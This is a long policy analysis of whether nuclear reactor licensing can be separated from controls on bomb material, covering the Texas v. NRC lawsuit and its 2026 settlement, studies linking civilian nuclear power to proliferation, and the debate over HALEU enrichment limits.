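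The principles that favor the advocates all give good reasons to control bombs, but not to leave reactors alone. To justify that, an advocate has to add that the government may require permission only when a city is at risk, or only when weapons are involved. Such a rule would also end the certification of airliners and the approval of new drugs. Some libertarians would welcome that, but most critics of the NRC haven't asked for it. Advocates who don't want to go that far can weigh costs and benefits instead, which could support strict control of HEU and a much shorter list of reactor rules, but not the end of licensing for large reactors.

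## Does US law already draw this line?

In December 2024 Texas, Utah and the startup Last Energy asked a federal court in Texas to rule that some small reactors don't need an NRC license. Two more startups, Deep Fission and Valar Atomics, joined them the next spring, along with Florida, Louisiana and the Arizona legislature. The Abundance Institute helped with this lawsuit, *Texas v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The plaintiffs argued that in 1954 Congress had separated the licensing of reactors from the control of their fuel, and that regulators had ignored the difference ever since.

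The Atomic Energy Act treats a reactor and its fuel as separate things to license. But it also requires a license for any reactor that could harm the public, whether or not the reactor has anything to do with weapons, so it doesn't support the case for ending the licensing of large reactors.

### The 1954 definition

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may build or run a "utilization facility" without a federal license. A device counts as one if it meets either of two tests. It meets the security test if the amount of special nuclear material it can use is "of significance to the common defense and security." It meets the safety test if it can use the material "in such manner as to affect the health and safety of the public." The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides by rule which devices qualify. A company seeking an exemption therefore has to show that its reactor meets neither test.

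The 1946 act had no such tests and covered anything "capable of making use of fissionable material." State of Texas et al.'s *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur* (2025) relies heavily on the change. It cites a May 1954 draft statement to Congress in which the AEC, the NRC's predecessor, called licensing "certain small reactors" unnecessary and said it was "glad to see these changes." It also cites a congressional report on the bill, which explained that a plant below the thresholds would be "exempt from licensing as a facility" but that its owner would still need a license for the special nuclear material inside. This is very close to the position of someone who opposes reactor licensing but supports controls on bomb material.

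In 1956 the AEC nevertheless wrote a rule that included "any nuclear reactor" in the definition. The only exceptions were reactors built or used mainly to make plutonium or uranium-233, which need a license under another name. According to an internal paper, the agency had considered health, safety and national security, but the paper contains no explanation of why every reactor met one of the tests. The rule still applies, even to a teaching reactor at Texas A&M University that produces five watts of heat.

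The plaintiffs had good evidence that Congress allowed regulators to exempt some reactors, but it is less clear that Congress required them to. In 1954 the AEC described its new power as "flexibility to exclude" devices, and the act leaves the decision to the commission. The plaintiffs answered that the tests must exclude something or Congress wouldn't have added them, and that since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of the statute it administers.

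### What would stay under control

In paragraph 24 of the complaint, the plaintiffs argue that their reading "hardly gives free rein" to the owners of small reactors. The owners would still face NRC oversight of their fuel, state regulation, export controls, restrictions on making weapons and a ban on weapons-grade material. In a later paragraph, the plaintiffs list the NRC rules that would remain, including those on guarding and accounting, and claim that the export rules "would prevent any proliferation risk." Few critics of licensing have been so specific about which controls they accept, although these plaintiffs also needed to reassure a judge.

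The reactor's owner would still need a federal license for the fuel. The NRC can let states license fissile material only in amounts too small to form a critical mass, and a working reactor core is by definition a critical mass.

Other protections depend on the reactor license and would end with it. The rule that requires armed guards at power plants applies to companies licensed to run a power reactor, so exempt reactors would lose the strongest protection against sabotage, though the controls on theft would remain. The complaint also lists insurance among the burdens on licensees but proposes none for exempt reactors. A company could then run a reactor without proving that it could pay for an accident.

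The promise about exports is weaker than it looks. The same section of the act forbids anyone to build or export a utilization facility without a license. If a small reactor isn't a utilization facility, the export ban doesn't cover it, and the plaintiffs concede in a footnote to their complaint that the reactor's components wouldn't be covered either. The NRC's export rules define the term separately, and the suit did not challenge that definition, but it rests on the same words in the statute. If a court had accepted the plaintiffs' reading, exporters would have had a strong argument for the same exemption. The fuel would still need an export license, but a foreign buyer might get fuel elsewhere.

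### How much uranium is significant?

To pass over the security test, the plaintiffs argued partly from quantity and partly from enrichment. The complaint gives no core mass for any of the three companies' power reactors. Suppose that a small reactor holds 10 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.95%:

$$10{,}000\ \text{kg} \times 0.0495 = 495\ \text{kg of uranium-235}$$

$$\frac{495\ \text{kg}}{75\ \text{kg}} = 6.6\ \text{IAEA significant quantities of LEU}$$

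A smaller core wouldn't help much. Last Energy's reactor would produce 20 megawatts of electricity, which takes about 60 megawatts of heat. At that power a reactor splits more than 20 kilograms of uranium and plutonium a year, so a core that lasts several years has to start with more than one significant quantity.

The reactor would also make plutonium. A large reactor makes about 200 kilograms a year, so one with a fiftieth of the power would make about 4 kilograms, or a significant quantity every two years. In November 1954, AEC staff suggested exempting plants that could produce less than 100 grams of special nuclear material a year. The plaintiffs cite this in their complaint as proof that the agency once knew how to set a threshold, but their power reactors would make about forty times the proposed limit.

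The argument from quantity is stronger for university reactors, though the complaint overstates it. Texas A&M's five-watt reactor contains 665 grams of uranium-235, which is below the lowest NRC category for LEU. The complaint says a much more powerful reactor at the University of Texas contains only 38 grams. That can't be right, because a chain reaction takes several hundred grams even under ideal conditions. The figure is probably for a single fuel element, and the core holds dozens. The University of Utah has a less powerful reactor of the same family, and its license allows up to 7.5 kilograms.

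For power reactors, the security argument has to depend on the fuel's low enrichment. This is reasonable, since NRC rules place any amount of such fuel in the lowest category. But Congress included all enriched uranium in special nuclear material, so the test still applies, even though low enrichment makes a given quantity less significant. The argument is also weaker for reactors that run on HALEU, which can fall into Category II.

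If low enrichment were enough, nearly every US power reactor would fall outside the security test, because they all run on LEU. State of Texas et al. accepted this and called it "a strong argument" even for the largest reactors, but their reason was the country's large supply of uranium. They compared reserves of 1,227 million pounds with the 2.6 million pounds that US reactors bought from domestic sources in 2023, and concluded that the reserves were almost 500 times larger. The reactors bought 51.6 million pounds in total that year, and at that rate the reserves would last about 24 years. The reserves are also unenriched, so the law doesn't count them as special nuclear material, and their size has little to do with whether someone could steal enriched fuel.

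On the plaintiffs' reading, the security test doesn't distinguish small power reactors from large ones, so whether a reactor needs a license would depend only on safety.

### Who would decide that a reactor is safe?

Last Energy plans to seal its reactor inside steel walls a foot thick. The company says that the worst "reasonable" accident would expose a member of the public to less than 0.01 millisieverts, while an abdominal CT scan delivers about 8. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, a person exposed to 0.01 millisieverts has a one-in-two-million chance of dying from it. In theory that "affects" health, but if a risk that small counts, the safety test can hardly exclude anything.

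The plaintiffs took their benchmark from a 1990 NRC policy, which would have exempted some uses of radioactive material that exposed people to less than 0.1 millisieverts a year. The policy never covered reactors, and Congress revoked it in 1992. The NRC said afterward that it still had the power to grant exemptions, so the benchmark has some value, but it's a weak precedent for exempting a power plant.

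More importantly, the accident dose is Last Energy's own figure. Before relying on it, someone has to check which accidents the company considered and whether the steel would hold, which is much of the work in a licensing review. Deep Fission, which wants to put reactors a mile underground, was still completing its design when it joined the suit, and Valar was working on a test reactor that would produce no electricity. The court would therefore have had to exempt commercial reactors whose designs were unfinished.

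Camacho (2025), in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*, asked Michael Buschbacher, the companies' lead lawyer, about the safety concern. He replied that the NRC would still have to decide whether a reactor was safe, and that only designs within limits the agency had approved would skip its licensing review. This proposal is much more moderate than abolishing reactor licensing, and it resembles Devanney's plan to certify a design once and then let companies build it. But the complaint requested that the court declare the companies' reactors exempt so long as their containment would prevent a hazardous release "under any credible scenario," and it left verification and inspection to the states. It didn't specify who would decide which scenarios were credible.

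The complaint also lacked a rule for sites with many small reactors. Last Energy has proposed 30 of them in Haskell County, Texas, which together would produce more than half as much power as a large reactor. If each had the illustrative core above, the site would hold 198 significant quantities of LEU. Valar wants to build 456 reactors on federal land in Utah, along with data centers and a fuel plant (nuclear-news, *Details emerge on Valar's Utah plans*, 2026). If regulators tested each reactor separately, they could exempt the whole site, even though a flood or an attack could damage many reactors at once.

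### Fifty regulators

In the 1950s, states asked for a larger role in licensing reactors. Patrick White of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new reactors, told Nuclear News that the debate lasted about five years (*Last Energy, Texas, Utah allege NRC overstepping in SMR regulation*, 2025). The conclusion was that states lacked the technical competence and that fifty sets of rules would be too confusing.

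White thought the question deserved a fresh look, but his colleague Judi Greenwald, who runs the alliance, opposed the plan. She told Camacho that a "patchwork" of state rules would make new reactors harder to sell at home and abroad, and that copying the NRC's expertise in every state would be expensive. Reactor developers who had worked with the NRC longer tended to agree. One said that the agency could already license advanced designs and that the public needed to trust the regulator. The NRC has also become faster. NuScale waited 41 months for its first design approval but only 22 months for its second, partly because the designs were similar.

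Buschbacher answered that states already regulate power plants differently, and that competition between them could produce a "race to the top." That may be true of permits and electricity prices. But a state that wants data centers has a reason to approve reactors quickly, and an accident could spread radiation into a neighboring state that had no say in the approval.

The legal basis for state safety rules is also uncertain. To show that states would regulate exempt reactors, the complaint cites a 1983 Supreme Court decision that let California block new nuclear plants for economic reasons. But the same decision left the regulation of radiation safety to the federal government. The plaintiffs could argue that the decision concerned plants the NRC licensed, so states would be free to regulate the rest. If a court disagreed, an exempt reactor might have no safety regulator except the office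 that licensed its fuel.

### The government's reply

The government said little about the meaning of the 1954 definition. Its first motion to dismiss argued mainly that the plaintiffs had sued too late and in the wrong court, according to *NRC to Texas, Utah and Last Energy*, by the law firm Haynes Boone. Federal law gives plaintiffs six years to challenge a rule, and Texas had been running reactors under this one since at least 1957. Challenges to NRC rules about licensees belong in the appeals courts. The government added that the plaintiffs could have asked the NRC to change the definition or exempt their reactors, and then sued if it refused.

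The plaintiffs answered both main points. In 2024 the Supreme Court had held that the six-year limit starts when a rule first injures the plaintiff, and the three companies were founded in 2019 and 2023. They also argued that a rule about who needs a license isn't a rule about licensees.

On the merits, the government pointed to the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the NRC to write guidance to "license and regulate micro-reactors." Congress evidently expected the agency to license at least some of them. But the law uses the 1954 act's definition of a utilization facility, so it doesn't show that every microreactor needs a license. The government's April 2025 reply to the amended complaint again relied on the ADVANCE Act and called the claims "without merit," according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC’s SMR licensing paused until September* (2025).

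### The settlement

By June 2025 both sides were asking the judge to pause the case so that they could negotiate and see what Executive Order 14300, issued the month before, would change. A person who attended meetings at the NRC told Camacho that an official from Trump's Department of Government Efficiency considered settling the suit part of his job there.

While the talks continued, the companies found a way to build test reactors without an NRC license. In October 2026 the Energy Department approved the safety analysis for Last Energy's pilot reactor at a Texas A&M campus, leaving one more review before startup, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026). Valar also had an authorization from the department. But the department has described these approvals as a way to speed research on test reactors, which makes them a poor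 fit for a plan to power data centers with 456 reactors. Deep Fission accepted in its *NRC Regulatory Engagement Plan* (2026) that a commercial plant would need an NRC license, and proposed to base its application on documents the Energy Department had already approved.

A settlement dated December 1, 2026 dismissed the case "with prejudice," so the plaintiffs can't bring the same claims again. No court ruled on what the 1954 definition means, and the 1956 rule remains in force. The terms appear in Deep Fission's December 4 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the automated summary in secwatch.observer's *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), the NRC did not admit that the claims had any merit. On December 2, it sent Deep Fission a letter promising to work in good faith on a way to license the company's reactor. This is a small concession,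 since the suit sought to remove some reactors from federal licensing altogether. Courts can't enforce the promise, and the letter doesn't guarantee a license or a date.

The plaintiffs gave up their objections to how the NRC had read "utilization facility" in certain proceedings, but they can still challenge a pending reactor rulemaking and anything the agency does later. Companies and states outside the case gave up nothing. The pending rulemaking may be the licensing overhaul that the NRC proposed in July, which its chairman hoped to have ready for a final commission review around the end of the year. As Patel describes it, the overhaul would ease the siting rules for reactors whose accidents would do little harm. It would also extend the term of a license to mass-produce reactors in a factory from 15 years to 40, though the NRC has never issued such a license. These changes would make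 small reactors easier to license without exempting them. If the NRC also reconsiders the definition of a utilization facility, a company that still wants an exemption could challenge the new decision without having to justify the delay since 1956.

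## Does civilian nuclear power help countries build bombs?

The plaintiffs in the Texas lawsuit told the court that export rules would prevent any proliferation from their reactors. Advocates who separate power from weapons assume more broadly that a country can run reactors without coming much closer to a bomb. The record partly supports them, since there is no clear case of a country that first ran power stations and then set out to build a bomb. But several countries got their bomb material from other civilian technology, mainly research reactors, reprocessing and enrichment, often with help from foreign suppliers.

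### Close to a bomb within the rules

A country with power reactors can buy enriched fuel abroad and store its used fuel, so it doesn't need its own enrichment or reprocessing plant. Burying used fuel also costs less than reprocessing it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. Most governments buy their fuel. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller counted 31 countries with working power reactors but only 12 that made fuel rods for the common water-cooled type.

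A government that builds an enrichment plant to fuel its reactors can also use it to make material for bombs. The anti-nuclear essay in The Wilson Quarterly estimated that 1% of the enrichment capacity needed for 2,500 large reactors could produce enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) for 500 bombs a year. At that ratio, a plant sized for one reactor could supply about 20 bombs a year, once its operators had rearranged the centrifuges. A reprocessing plant can be even more convenient for making bombs, since its usual product is separated plutonium.

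Analysts say a country has latent capability when it has no bomb but could make one fairly quickly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows this, and any member may leave on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. A government can therefore obey every rule while it collects most of what it would need for a bomb. Sokolski adds that a declared plant could make weapons-usable material before inspectors noticed.

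Miller cites a count of 21 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons. Fifteen of them had nuclear power programs. Some governments deliberately stop at this stage because being close to a bomb may deter enemies or improve their bargaining position without bringing the sanctions that a bomb would. Miller responds that a country that stops short of a bomb can't start a nuclear war, which is a real advantage but lasts only as long as the government chooses not to build one.

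The United States has often tried to persuade other governments to give up making their own nuclear fuel. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) describes several such proposals, including the "Gold Standard," a version of the 123 agreement in which the partner renounces both enrichment and reprocessing. Devanney thinks this demand goes beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Miller opposes it because the customer can buy from Russia instead.

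### India, Iran and Japan

The plutonium for India's first bomb came from a research reactor. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply the reactor, CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use them peacefully, but no international inspectors checked. India built a reprocessing plant, separated plutonium from the CIRUS fuel, and in 1974 set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion." CIRUS generated no electricity, so the episode is weak evidence against power stations. But according to Miller, India had used its power program to justify the facilities that made the material. The exporting countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to the test.

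Iran reached the same threshold through enrichment. Its first centrifuge designs came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer. He had copied them while working for a supplier to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power plants. Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, didn't start up until 2011 and runs on Russian fuel, so the station never needed the enrichment plant at Natanz. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67% and shrank its stockpile, so that it would have needed about a year to produce enough HEU for one bomb. The United States withdrew in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%, far above what any power reactor requires.

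Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%:

$$440\ \text{kg} \times 0.60 = 264\ \text{kg of uranium-235}$$

$$\frac{264\ \text{kg}}{25\ \text{kg}} \approx 10.6\ \text{significant quantities}$$

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 60%. For every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant must remove about 992 to reach 90%, and it has already removed about 988 of those at 60%. Iran made its 60% uranium in declared plants while inspectors were visiting them. The inspectors lost access to the uranium after the attacks and still hadn't accounted for it at the start of 2026.

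Japan had 54 power reactors before the Fukushima accident and has never tried to build a bomb. It can enrich uranium, and it keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, over a thousand significant quantities. Miller credits the nuclear industry with some of Japan's restraint. Japan would probably lose imported uranium and foreign trade if it started a weapons program, and after North Korea's test in 2006, industry officials opposed even discussing nuclear weapons. But Japan also has American protection and a public that strongly opposes nuclear weapons, and nobody can say how much each of these factors contributes to its restraint.

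### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful use. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced threats to their security. Even training scientists raised the likelihood, and he concluded that no kind of assistance is "proliferation-proof." In his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*, he sorted the agreements by type and found that those related to nuclear power were also associated with more weapons programs.

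*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies from four critics. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had linked proliferation in separate research to "sensitive" assistance, meaning enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. If that is the dangerous kind, a count of all agreements mixes it with a great deal of harmless help. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign agreements and send students abroad. Finally, signing an agreement doesn't mean that anything gets built.

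Miller asked a narrower question. He counted a country as having an energy program only if it had a power reactor running or under construction, which excluded research reactors. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, he checked whether the country started to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. He also looked at how often weapons programs succeeded and how the United States responded to them.

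| Miller's measure | No power reactor | Power reactor running or being built |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons program | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programs that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons program | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated it | 15.2% | 48.1% |
| Years of a weapons program with US sanctions in force | 8.9% | 29% |

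The top row looks bad for nuclear power. But countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without a power program. Miller adjusted for this with a logistic regression, which has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta E + \gamma X$$

where $p$ is the chance of starting a weapons program in a given year, $E$ is 1 for a country with an energy program and 0 otherwise, and $X$ stands for the other characteristics. An energy program multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$. With no adjustment for wealth or industry, $\beta$ was about 1.0, so the odds were about 2.7 times as high. After the adjustment they were only 1.4 times as high, whereas industrial capacity multiplied them by 7.24. Miller tried nine versions with different definitions and adjustments. In seven, energy programs went with slightly lower odds, and in none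 was the effect statistically significant.

These results rest on very few cases. Miller's percentages imply about 15 new weapons programs in the whole period, only about four of them in countries with a power reactor running or being built. Leaving out Iran, whose power project was dormant when its weapons work began, cuts the unadjusted odds ratio from 2.7 to 2.1. The uncertainty range around 2.7 is also wide, from slightly reduced odds to odds about eight times as high. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. Even a 1.4-fold increase would matter, because it would raise a country's chance of starting a weapons program over 40 years from about 8% to about 11%.

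The study therefore counts against a large effect but can't rule out a modest one. It also doesn't show that reactors prevent proliferation. Ben Heard, an Australian advocate for nuclear power, wrote that Miller had found countries with nuclear power "empirically less likely" to start a weapons program. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, correctly called this false.

Much of the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller comes from how they classify countries. Between 1945 and 2003, by Miller's count, 24 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but did not begin building a power reactor. Five of them, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, pursued nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann counts these five as recipients of civilian help, while Miller counts them as countries without an energy program, which raises the rate of weapons programs in his comparison group. Similarly, CIRUS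 was the kind of assistance that worried Fuhrmann, but Miller doesn't count it as an energy program.

Both could be right, because training, research reactors and sensitive technology may help a government that wants a bomb, while a power station adds little to what that government already has. An advocate of nuclear power can fairly cite Miller to defend ordinary power reactors, but not to defend everything suppliers sell as peaceful.

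### Why a power program may restrain a government

Miller thinks power programs make bombs technically easier to build, but that politics cancels most of the advantage. Foreign companies and inspectors visit the plants, and intelligence agencies know which buildings and scientists to watch. A government that wants to keep its weapons work secret may do better without a power station. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to be capable of building a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq turned to enrichment instead, largely unnoticed, and was probably a few years from a crude bomb when the Gulf War began.

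The intelligence figures in the table only partly support this. When a country had a power program, analysts underestimated its weapons program much less often but overestimated it much more often. They were right a little over a third of the time, with or without a power program. They seem to have been more suspicious of countries with reactors but not much better informed. Suspicion can still lead to pressure, and countries with both programs faced American sanctions more than three times as often.

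Sanctions also hurt a country more if it depends on imported fuel. In the late 1940s Sweden planned reactors that would generate electricity and produce plutonium for bombs as a by-product. By 1963 its officials had found that water-cooled reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States sold that uranium at a low price and required inspections in return, partly to draw countries away from reactors better suited to making weapons. Sweden became dependent on American technology and gave up the idea of a bomb, though it had other reasons too.

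Taiwan and South Korea had nuclear weapons programs in the 1970s. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said they had to accept because nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to withhold reactors from South Korea unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both governments ended their weapons programs, but both also relied on the United States to defend them, so the threat of losing fuel or reactors might not have been enough on its own.

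Other governments built bombs despite having power programs. A power program gives other countries leverage, but they have to be willing to use it. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it needed their help for other purposes. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb.

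U.S. allies' willingness to forgo nuclear weapons may be declining. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, describes the old bargain, in which the United States protected its allies and they renounced nuclear weapons, and traces a reexamination of it to Trump's first term. A task force at Harvard's Belfer Center warned in 2025 that doubts about American commitments could lead allies to reconsider. If Japan or South Korea lost confidence in that protection, its government might decide to build a bomb even though doing so could hurt its nuclear industry.

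### The case against all nuclear power

Lovins and colleagues denied that governments could keep the safe parts of the industry and control the rest. They pointed out that bomb makers can use the plutonium from ordinary power reactors, and that in 1980 those reactors produced about 30 tonnes of it a year, a third of it in countries without nuclear weapons. Supporters of reprocessing had argued that restricting commercial plants was pointless because a country could quickly build a crude one. Scientists at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, had sketched a plant that could supposedly separate a bomb's worth of plutonium every week after about a year of construction. Lovins and colleagues responded that if reprocessing was that easy, used fuel in storage was also dangerous, and so was every reactor that produced it.

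They also argued that a simple centrifuge, though much less efficient than a commercial one, could slowly enrich natural uranium or fresh reactor fuel to bomb grade. They distrusted the IAEA, which had detected diversions too small for a bomb and decided these weren't worth reporting to the countries that had supplied the material. They concluded that nuclear power was "the main driving force behind proliferation" and welcomed what they took to be its collapse in the market.

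The technical part of this has held up fairly well. But if simple centrifuges can turn natural uranium into bomb material, a government doesn't need a power reactor to get a bomb. Lovins and colleagues could answer that the power industry still supplies the uranium, the equipment and an innocent explanation for buying them, and that buyers would be conspicuous without it. Iraq is evidence against them, since it had no power program and American intelligence still missed most of its work. The evidence isn't decisive, because Iraq was buying when nuclear commerce was widespread, and nobody has observed how conspicuous a buyer would be without that commerce.

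Events since 1980 fit less well with the claim that civilian nuclear power is the main cause of proliferation. The world's reactors now produce more than three times as much electricity as they did then, but only Pakistan and North Korea have since acquired nuclear weapons and kept them, and North Korea has never had a working nuclear power station. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. In a reply published with the Wilson Quarterly essay, Max Schulz blamed the threats from Iran and North Korea on their governments' ambitions and the weakness of international institutions.

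Opponents have a better argument about scale. Goldston (2011), in *Climate Change, Nuclear Power, and Nuclear Proliferation*, considered a scenario in which nuclear power grew twelvefold by 2100 to supply 30% of all electricity. He judged the proliferation risk "daunting" by mid-century even with today's type of reactor, and much greater if countries then switched to fast reactors, which can breed and burn plutonium. Goldston worked at a fusion laboratory and recommended fusion as the safer option, but the concern about scale doesn't depend on his view of fusion. More reactors need more enrichment, and a country with a large fleet has a better excuse to build its own enrichment plant. Inspectors who can keep track of a few such plants might struggle with dozens.

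### When nonproliferation did restrict American nuclear power

After India's test, American officials began to doubt whether anyone should separate plutonium for commercial use. President Ford announced in 1976 that reprocessing should wait until the world could control the proliferation risk, and in April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely. That December, at the Carter administration's request, the NRC used its licensing power to serve nonproliferation by ending its proceedings on recycled plutonium fuel and on most of the related license applications. A nearly complete private reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, never opened.

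Carter hoped other countries would follow the American example. Britain and France kept reprocessing. Lovins and colleagues report that Washington tried only mild persuasion, though it had a legal veto over fuel it had enriched. It was much tougher on weaker customers. In the 1970s it blocked or limited planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. A 1978 law then required most countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities before they could buy American reactors or fuel. These measures probably slowed proliferation more than closing Barnwell did.

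The halt on reprocessing did little harm to American nuclear power. President Reagan lifted it in 1981, but companies showed little interest in reprocessing because fresh uranium was cheaper than recycled plutonium. Carter's policy also encouraged ordinary water-cooled reactors, at home and for export, as long as nobody reprocessed the fuel. Lovins and colleagues saw this encouragement as the policy's main weakness.

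Some defenders of nuclear power suspect that the wider burden on American reactors was also deliberate, a way to keep bomb technology from spreading by holding back the whole industry. The suspicion isn't absurd, given that Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner in the 1970s, called nuclear energy programs "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons."

But the timing doesn't fit. The wait for a construction permit nearly tripled between 1966 and 1970, well before India's test, and the requirements that followed concerned pipes, cooling and fires. Meanwhile, officials who worried about proliferation were promoting reactors. A National Security Council report in 1957 argued that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would help persuade other countries to accept safeguards, and a government study in May 1974 recommended "a vigorous US program of commercial nuclear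 cooperation" for much the same reason. Officials also kept the price of enriched uranium low, which they would have been unlikely to do if they wanted to hold back the industry.

Even Sokolski (2010), a prominent critic of nuclear exports, argues in *Nuclear Power's Global Expansion* that market economics did more than any other force to keep most countries from starting or finishing large nuclear programs. Governments and companies once expected 4,000 plants worldwide by 2000 but never built almost 90% of them. Some of the cost of nuclear plants came from safety rules, but any benefit to nonproliferation would be a side effect of those rules.

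### Reactors at home and reactors abroad

The studies by Fuhrmann and Miller concern countries that might acquire a bomb. The United States already has thousands of bombs, along with the plants and people to make more, so another power station in Texas gives it no new military capability. Schulz observed that the country could close all its commercial reactors and "still face a serious proliferation threat worldwide." This supports the critics who want lighter safety reviews at home, provided the controls on the fuel remain.

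U.S. decisions about civilian nuclear power can still affect other countries. A reactor design that already runs in the United States is easier to sell abroad, and a company that sells abroad may have to compete with suppliers who scrutinize buyers less. If the United States resumed commercial reprocessing, it would also have a harder time persuading South Korea not to reprocess. Even so, a domestic safety review is not a good tool against proliferation, because export licenses and 123 agreements let the government judge the buyer directly.

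Miller's argument gives supporters of nonproliferation a reason to want a stronger American nuclear industry. The United States could threaten to cut off Taiwan's reactor fuel because it supplied that fuel. By 2017, American companies had export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, while Russia dominated the market. If slow licensing contributed to that decline, it may have reduced American influence over other countries' nuclear programs. But American companies also lost business because their reactors were expensive and late, and faster licensing won't bring those customers back if the next plants are too.

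## Has deregulation since 2025 left controls on bomb material alone?

If reactor licensing and controls on bomb material are separable, a government should be able to loosen one without loosening the other. The United States has been partly testing this idea since May 23, 2025, when President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. One, Executive Order 14300, started a rewrite of the NRC's licensing rules. Another, Executive Order 14302, dealt with fuel, including plutonium from old weapons.

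Deregulation since 2025 has extended to controls on bomb material, though so far mostly in proposals and plans. The NRC wants fewer drills at plants that hold HEU, and the Energy Department has been negotiating to supply weapons plutonium to reactor startups. But the amounts of material that require the heaviest guarding under American rules haven't changed, and the NRC has proposed stricter protection against theft for some HALEU.

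### Uranium just under the 20% line

Many new reactor designs need HALEU because ordinary fuel has too little uranium-235 for them. In a very small core, too many neutrons escape into the shielding, so the fuel needs more uranium-235. Some designs use TRISO fuel, which is made of uranium grains less than a millimeter across in coatings that withstand extreme heat. The uranium-238 in these grains absorbs more neutrons than usual. Fast reactors, such as the one TerraPower is building in Wyoming, don't slow their neutrons and need more than 12% uranium-235 if they run on uranium. Most designers want 19.75%, just under the 20% at which uranium becomes HEU, because extra uranium-235 makes almost every design problem easier.

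Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that regulators had set the enrichment threshold for weapons-usable uranium too high. The five authors, who included Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb, estimated that uranium enriched above about 12% could be used in a practical weapon and that a single new reactor might hold enough of it.

Kemp and colleagues base part of their case on history. In 1954 the AEC, relying on studies from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% was unusable in a weapon in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% was of "weapon significance" in large enough amounts. The agency allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20% only in amounts smaller than that. After another study in the 1960s, it wrote domestic security rules that exempted any quantity enriched to less than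 20%, and the NRC adopted the 20% line in 1979. The reasons are still classified. Kemp and colleagues suspect that officials saw little danger because only research reactors used HALEU, and each held too little for a bomb. Officials also expected plutonium to become the main reactor fuel, which would have made HALEU a minor worry.

The amounts are much larger now. The Energy and Defense Departments are funding more than ten designs whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. Kemp and colleagues asked Congress to order a review by weapons-laboratory experts, with an independent check because the Energy Department was also paying to develop the fuel. They thought the review should lead to an enrichment limit of 10% to 12% for power reactors or, if companies kept using higher enrichments, to moving significant amounts of HALEU from Category II to Category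 I, where sites must prevent theft rather than only detect it early. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman 2025) took up the move to Category I.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional association, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. This doesn't answer the point about quantity. The society objected more convincingly that the authors had already announced what their proposed review should find. It also wanted any new limit to come through the IAEA, since a limit set by the United States alone would depart from the international definition.

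In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) argued that Kemp and colleagues had exaggerated how practical such a weapon would be. They noted that Carson Mark, a former Los Alamos weapons designer whom Kemp and colleagues cited in support, had also told Congress that the penalties of using such low enrichment were "quite tremendous." Their objection about cost is stronger. Kemp and colleagues had written that a lower enrichment limit would have "only modest economic consequences" for many designs, but their source was a workshop on microreactors, the smallest kind. Cosgrove and Read expect a 10% to 12% limit to end some small designs altogether. Fast reactor developers would have to abandon their designs or switch to plutonium, and using plutonium would hardly help nonproliferation.

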